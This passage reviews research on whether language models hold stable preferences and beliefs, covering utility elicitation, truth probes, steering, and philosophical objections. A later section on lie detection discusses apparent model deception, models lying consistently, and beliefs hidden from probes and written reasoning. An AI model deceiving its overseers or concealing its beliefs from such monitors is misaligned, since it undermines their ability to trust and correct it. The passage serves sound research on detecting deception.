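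*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, provides some of the best-known evidence for stability. The study asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, then looked for a single set of utilities that would explain the choices. It found that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this procedure with seven models and then tested whether the preferences motivated the models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used to fit them. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Other language models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor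 had promised. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low in 51.2 per cent of decided cases, which is no better than chance. Work done after an appeal to make a real effort beat work done without one 76.8 per cent of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that such preferences need not act as incentives. But a model may have wanted to save a thousand lives without believing that a better essay would save them. The models did worse work when the sponsor promised something harmful, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, training could have made them reluctant to help with anything that sounds harmful, even if they didn't believe the promise. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

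Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a model's choices considerably. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card had the smallest. People respond to such cues too, so this sensitivity alone is not a reason to deny that models have preferences. According to research reviewed in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), instructions to play a character can also change a model's preferences substantially. The same paper cites a 2024 study that found approximately stable moral preferences.

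*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) allows for mistakes when inferring models' preferences. Three models played games in which a player's own earnings could conflict with the other player's earnings, with equality or with the environment. If a model contributes little to a common fund, it may care little about the other player, or it may have failed to think beyond the current round. The researchers therefore estimated each model's preferences together with its tendencies to plan only one step ahead, to repeat itself and to choose at random. They also told the model what rule the other player would follow, so that they didn't have to guess what the model expected.

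Preferences estimated from standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. This is better evidence of stable preferences than consistent answers to one kind of question. However, most of the players had instructions to care about particular things, such as the environment, so the estimates may have carried over between games partly because the models were following those instructions.

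## Testing language models for beliefs

To predict a language model's choices, a researcher needs to know what it believes as well as what it prefers. Each theory of belief suggests a way to test for beliefs, but each test is difficult to apply to language models for a different reason.

| If believing that p is | a researcher should | but with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| being ready to bet on p | offer it bets | it can't receive the winnings |
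| behaving as if p were true | question it in many ways | its answers vary with the wording |
| being predictable as a believer that p | check whether beliefs and goals together predict what it does | its goals are uncertain too |
| storing a representation that p | look for one in its activations | other information can look much the same |
| being in a state with the right causes and effects | change the state and see what follows | nobody has a complete list of the right effects |

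*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that betting fails as a test of a language model's beliefs because it works only on someone who can collect the money and cares about it. With people, an experimenter can pay them according to the accuracy of the probabilities they state. Under one such scheme, the Brier score, someone who states a probability of x gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. Suppose a woman believes to degree 0.7 that it will rain. If she says 0.7, she can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars. If she exaggerates and says 0.9, she can expect only 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75 dollars, so she earns more by being honest. Developers can reward a model for good forecasts during training, but this changes the model instead of measuring what it already believes.

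Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the model. Researchers can record every activation, alter any of them, and repeat a conversation without the previous attempt affecting the model, none of which they can do with a person.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

A model's activations for a sentence are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. If the points for true sentences tend to lie on one side and those for false sentences on the other, the direction from false to true may be how the model represents truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for judging such a proposed representation, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

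A state fails on accuracy if it is equally likely to mark "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is in France" as true. We credit a model with beliefs partly to explain why it does so well, and a state that is right half the time can't explain that. The test has to use settled facts that the model should have learned. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with Davidson's advice on interpreting a stranger, which is to start with topics such as whether it is raining and leave topics such as monetary policy for later.

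In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, and the probes scored impressively. Their sentences included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann added negations. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences, which showed that they had not been detecting truth.

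A state fails on coherence if it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false. It should also treat combined statements consistently, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's degrees of belief in the two should add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues built a probe around this kind of consistency in 2022, but it also performed poorly on negated statements. Many things besides truth are coherent. In a carefully plotted detective story, either the butler did it or he didn't, so a probe trained only for coherence might pick up what is true in some story rather than what is true in the world.

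Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work for every subject. A direction that runs from false to true for sentences about cities, but from true to false for sentences about numbers, would fail. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found something a little like this in 2023, when the direction for statements such as "Paris is in France" differed from the direction for their negations. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, later work by Bürger and colleagues found two directions, a general one for truth and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. With invented numbers, the activations might look like this:

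| Sentence | General direction | Direction that depends on "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins are birds (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penguins are fish (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins are not fish (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Penguins are not birds (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences may learn to use the sum. The sum separates true from false perfectly for affirmative sentences but not at all for negative ones, so the probe does no better than guessing on negative sentences. This would explain much of the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found, though not why some training on negations helped so little.

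Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody would know where to look for them.

The last criterion, use, excludes states that have no effect on what the model does. Suppose a researcher pushes the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then asks the model whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the state may have no effect. The test is harder to apply when the model's goals are unknown, because true beliefs help both a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them, but the two will say different things.

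### Results from probes and steering

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the activations of the residual stream (the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) and on the outputs of individual attention heads (the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones).

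Large models did well on accuracy, since their activations clearly distinguished true statements from false ones. They also did well on use, because their behaviour reliably changed when Mendozza and Søgaard shifted their activations along the directions the probes had found. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support ascribing beliefs to language models on some standard accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism.

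This is a considerable advance on the probes of 2022 and 2023. But those probes failed most obviously on coherence, and the results for coherence are still the weakest. Steering results also need careful interpretation, because an intervention strong enough to change an answer may change more than one belief.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) deals with this better by tracing how the effect comes about. It examined when models retract an answer they have just given. Models tended to retract answers they represented as incorrect and to stand by those they represented as correct, even where these representations were mistaken. Steering a model towards "correct" suppressed retractions, and steering it towards "incorrect" produced many more. Much as doubt does in people, steering towards "incorrect" also made the model pay more attention to its answer and continue more often with information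 that could be used to check it, such as the birthplace of the person it had named.

Most of the evidence also comes from short artificial sentences, whereas a lie detector would have to judge text that a model writes itself. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues object in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that these sentences are unrealistic, which limits what one can conclude about model-written text.

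### What a model can represent from text alone

A model might represent things other than truth. Goldstein and Levinstein examine the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet the conditions of each.

| Condition on a representation | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | Probes can read the information from activations |
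| It affects what the system does | Altering the activations alters the output |
| It takes part in sensible reasoning | Models handle cases that they did not meet in training |
| Its structure mirrors what it represents | Models arrange colours and directions much as people do |
| Some process selected it for doing this | Training keeps the connections that improve prediction |

Their main example is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on the board game Othello. The model received only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules and no picture of the board, yet it learned to continue a list with legal moves. Probes of its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

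The activations might have recorded only the moves, and a powerful enough probe could have computed the board from those. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. They also excluded all games with one of the four possible openings from the training data, and the model played those games just as well.

As evidence of structure, Goldstein and Levinstein draw on a study in which GPT-3 was given a few reds paired with their numerical colour codes and could then match blues to their codes. It had never seen a colour, but it had learned from text how colours are related. The experimenters also systematically altered the codes to check that the model wasn't just recalling pairs from its training.

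Some results are evidence against a simple account of what these models represent. Later researchers suggested that the Othello model gets from the board to its moves by thousands of separate rules of thumb rather than a few principles. Probe results also depend on the researcher's categories. Friedman and Duede point out that classifying the squares by colour gives very different results from classifying them relative to the player whose turn it is. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that representations in language models may be complicated and depend heavily on context.

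### The octopus and the parrot

Many critics think a system trained only on text can't represent anything beyond the text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them. The other then describes a catapult she has invented. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus won't know what she is talking about, because it has never encountered anything on land.

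Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause the text about them, so a long causal chain connects cats to the model. Representation also doesn't always require the thing represented to cause the representation. A barometer indicates a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. A sufficiently clever octopus could also form hypotheses about what produces the messages, just as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. Many models now process images as well as text.

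These replies show that the lack of senses doesn't settle the matter, but not that the octopus understands catapults. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether it does. That would depend on what is going on inside the octopus, which the story leaves out.

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) raise a related objection. They describe language models as "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability without regard to meaning. The argument is that developers train the models to predict words, so predicting words is all they do. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favors reproduction, but it produced animals that keep track of where food is. Likewise, some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook.

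Neel Nanda and colleagues observed such a change in a small experiment. They trained a network to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first the network memorised the training examples, scoring 100 per cent on these and very badly on new ones. With much more training, it developed a general method that amounts to moving round a circle, and solved the new examples too. The reward was the same throughout, so we can't tell from the reward alone which method a network uses.

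### From representing to acting

On nearly every theory, representations count as beliefs only if they also combine with desires to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that language models meet this condition is inconclusive. Coding agents provide the best case in favour. They divide a task into parts, edit several files, run tests and try something else when the tests fail. It is natural to explain this behaviour by what the agent believes about the program and what it is trying to achieve.

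Three things complicate this explanation. The user sets the agent's goal. Many agents start each session with no memory of the last, although some products now save notes between sessions. An agent's behaviour also reflects its pretraining, its later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them, so what looks like one set of goals may be a mix of goals from different sources.

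Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. If a slight change of wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two answers. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the varied behavior, and the model may often say things it doesn't believe.

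The idea of separate agents fits the way people use these systems, but it means that a test in one conversation provides little evidence about the next. The idea of a hidden goal is riskier because any inconsistency could then count as a lie, so no set of answers would be evidence that a model has no stable beliefs. To test this hypothesis, a researcher would need evidence of the model's beliefs other than its answers.

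### Whether to start with the insides or the behaviour

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a research programme for getting such evidence, which he calls propositional interpretability. It aims to interpret an AI system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. One of its goals is "thought logging", a record of what a system believes, wants and considers probable at each moment. Existing probes are a very limited start, since they can check a given sentence but can't list what the model has in mind.

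Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can identify beliefs without much more work on behaviour. Their main example is Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A nurse who finds an unlabelled bottle may treat it as poisonous when she puts it away, without believing that it is. Such acceptance guides what she does, fits with her other plans and can concern any subject, so it could meet much the same criteria as a belief. The difference shows only when circumstances change. Evidence about the bottle should change what she believes, whereas a change in what is at stake should affect only what she accepts.

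Researchers could run the same test on a coding agent that treats a backup as out of date. They could first change the evidence, such as the file's date, and then change only how much harm a mistake would do. If the agent stops treating the backup as out of date when a mistake would do little harm, it had probably accepted this as a precaution rather than believed it. A probe trained on true and false sentences wouldn't detect the difference, because its training data wasn't designed to distinguish the two.

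Friedman and Duede support their case with examples from neuroscience. Nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would discover that birds fly. Some fish navigate by producing electric fields. Researchers at first studied how these fish respond to signals that reach the whole body. Watching the fish hunt showed that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey disturbs the field much more locally. When researchers imitated these local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the instructions, the type of request, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see.

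Friedman and Duede raise a similar doubt about a study of intentions. When a model has chosen a rhyme word to end a couplet, other suitable rhymes still influence the line it writes. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as evidence that the model is not really committed to the chosen word. They reply that people committed to a plan also choose steps that leave a good alternative open.

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they answer questions and make suggestions, and anything that can do so has both. On this view, evidence from inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that it has beliefs. They imagine a module that governs how a brain works but isn't part of its neural circuits. Researchers who recorded only the neurons would miss this module, which is needed to explain the brain.

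A critic can accept that a model produces good answers but deny that it "answers" in the sense that requires belief. The people outside Searle's Chinese room also called the slips of paper "answers". The imagined module is a weak analogy too, because researchers can record every calculation in a language model, though they may not understand what they have recorded.

Friedman and Duede are right that a probe's label needs support from behaviour, and the criterion of use already requires some. But researchers can sometimes probe a model before studying its behaviour. The Othello probes showed what kind of error to look for in the model's moves, and if a model is hiding what it believes, its behaviour may be poor evidence of its beliefs.

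### Beliefs that shift with the conversation

People expect beliefs to last. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how far this expectation should apply to language models, since a model's weights normally stay fixed during use but a conversation can still give it new information. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that believing something requires being able to give it up when faced with strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein think models can meet this condition within a conversation, because models adapt to examples and corrections.

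It is difficult to distinguish learning from mere suggestibility. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studied how probes for truth respond to the sentences that come before the one being judged, and found that the directions these probes identify are sensitive to context. Some sensitivity is desirable. After "The main lift has broken down", a model should be less inclined to represent "The main lift is working" as true, but a remark about the weather should not have the same effect.

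*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that external manipulations changed models' internal beliefs, and that these beliefs then drove the models' choices. If pressure from an insistent user works in the same way, a model that gives way may represent the user's claim as true for the rest of the conversation, rather than just saying what the user wants to hear.

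### Why lies are hard to identify

A statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false when making it. Researchers who build lie detectors usually establish in one conversation what a model believes, then put the model in a situation that encourages it to say the opposite. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that the new situation may have changed the belief.

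In one example, Smith and colleagues instructed Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which looks like a lie. But when they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually still said it was Qwen. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, so Gemini was not just being obedient. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its statement was false but honest, and a researcher who labels it a lie will be testing the lie detector against a wrong label.

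Other supposed lies look more like fiction. MASK, a widely used test of honesty, includes a scenario in which the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described snapping to attention and keeping its face a mask of calm. An actor who says false things on stage isn't lying, and the model seems to have taken the question as a request to write a scene. When asked who would write such instructions, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

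Behaviour that misleads may be only a habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. The owner can test this by looking plainly sceptical. A dog that goes on whining in the same way is probably acting from habit, whereas a poker player who sees that nobody believes his bluff will try something else. To test a model in the same way, one can change what it is told about the listener's beliefs and see whether it adapts its statements to them.

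Repeated questioning is usually a good way to find out what a model believes, but it is least reliable when the model is lying consistently. A model's written reasoning can reveal a lie if it states an intention to deceive. But a researcher who relies on it will count as honest every deception that the reasoning doesn't mention, and may end up with a detector that only recognises talk about deceiving. If a probe indicates "false" and the model answers "true", the model may be lying, but it may also be unsure, or the probe may have found something other than belief.

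A lie detector can still be useful if it catches some lies that people would miss. But researchers lack a set of cases clear enough to show how many it catches. Such cases would have to come from experiments that first establish what the model believes in the same situation where it makes the statement.

### Agents that keep their beliefs in English

Some agents store what they have learned as readable text. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. A program around a language model gives each inhabitant a file of English sentences, which starts with a description of the inhabitant's life and goals. The program adds what the inhabitant observes, then selects the memories that seem important and relevant. The language model uses these memories to write general conclusions and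 a plan for the day.

One inhabitant had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She went round the town inviting people and asking what they would like to do, and worked their suggestions into her plans. To an observer who didn't know about the party, these conversations would have seemed unrelated.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents meet even Fodor's demanding conditions for having beliefs and desires. Beliefs must be capable of being true or false, and desires of being fulfilled or not. Both must have effects, and the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want, must be largely true of them. The sentences in the file have meanings and affect what the agent does, and one can predict its behaviour from them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that English is these agents' inner language, in Fodor's sense.

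They acknowledge that some theories give a different answer. On Schwitzgebel's theory, the agents may be only borderline believers, and a theory that defines belief by the detailed workings of human psychology may imply that they have no beliefs at all.

Even on Fodor's theory, the argument depends on how the language model uses the file. A sentence in the file has no effect until the program selects it and the model responds to it. The model also has representations from training, which may contradict the file. But a readable file makes the criterion of use much easier to test, because an experimenter can change its contents without a probe. Suppose she adds the sentence "The café will be closed on Valentine's Day" to the memory of the agent that plans to hold the party there. If the agent looks for another place and tells the guests, the sentence is working as a belief. If the agent still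 sends everyone to the café, it doesn't believe the sentence, even though the sentence is in its memory.
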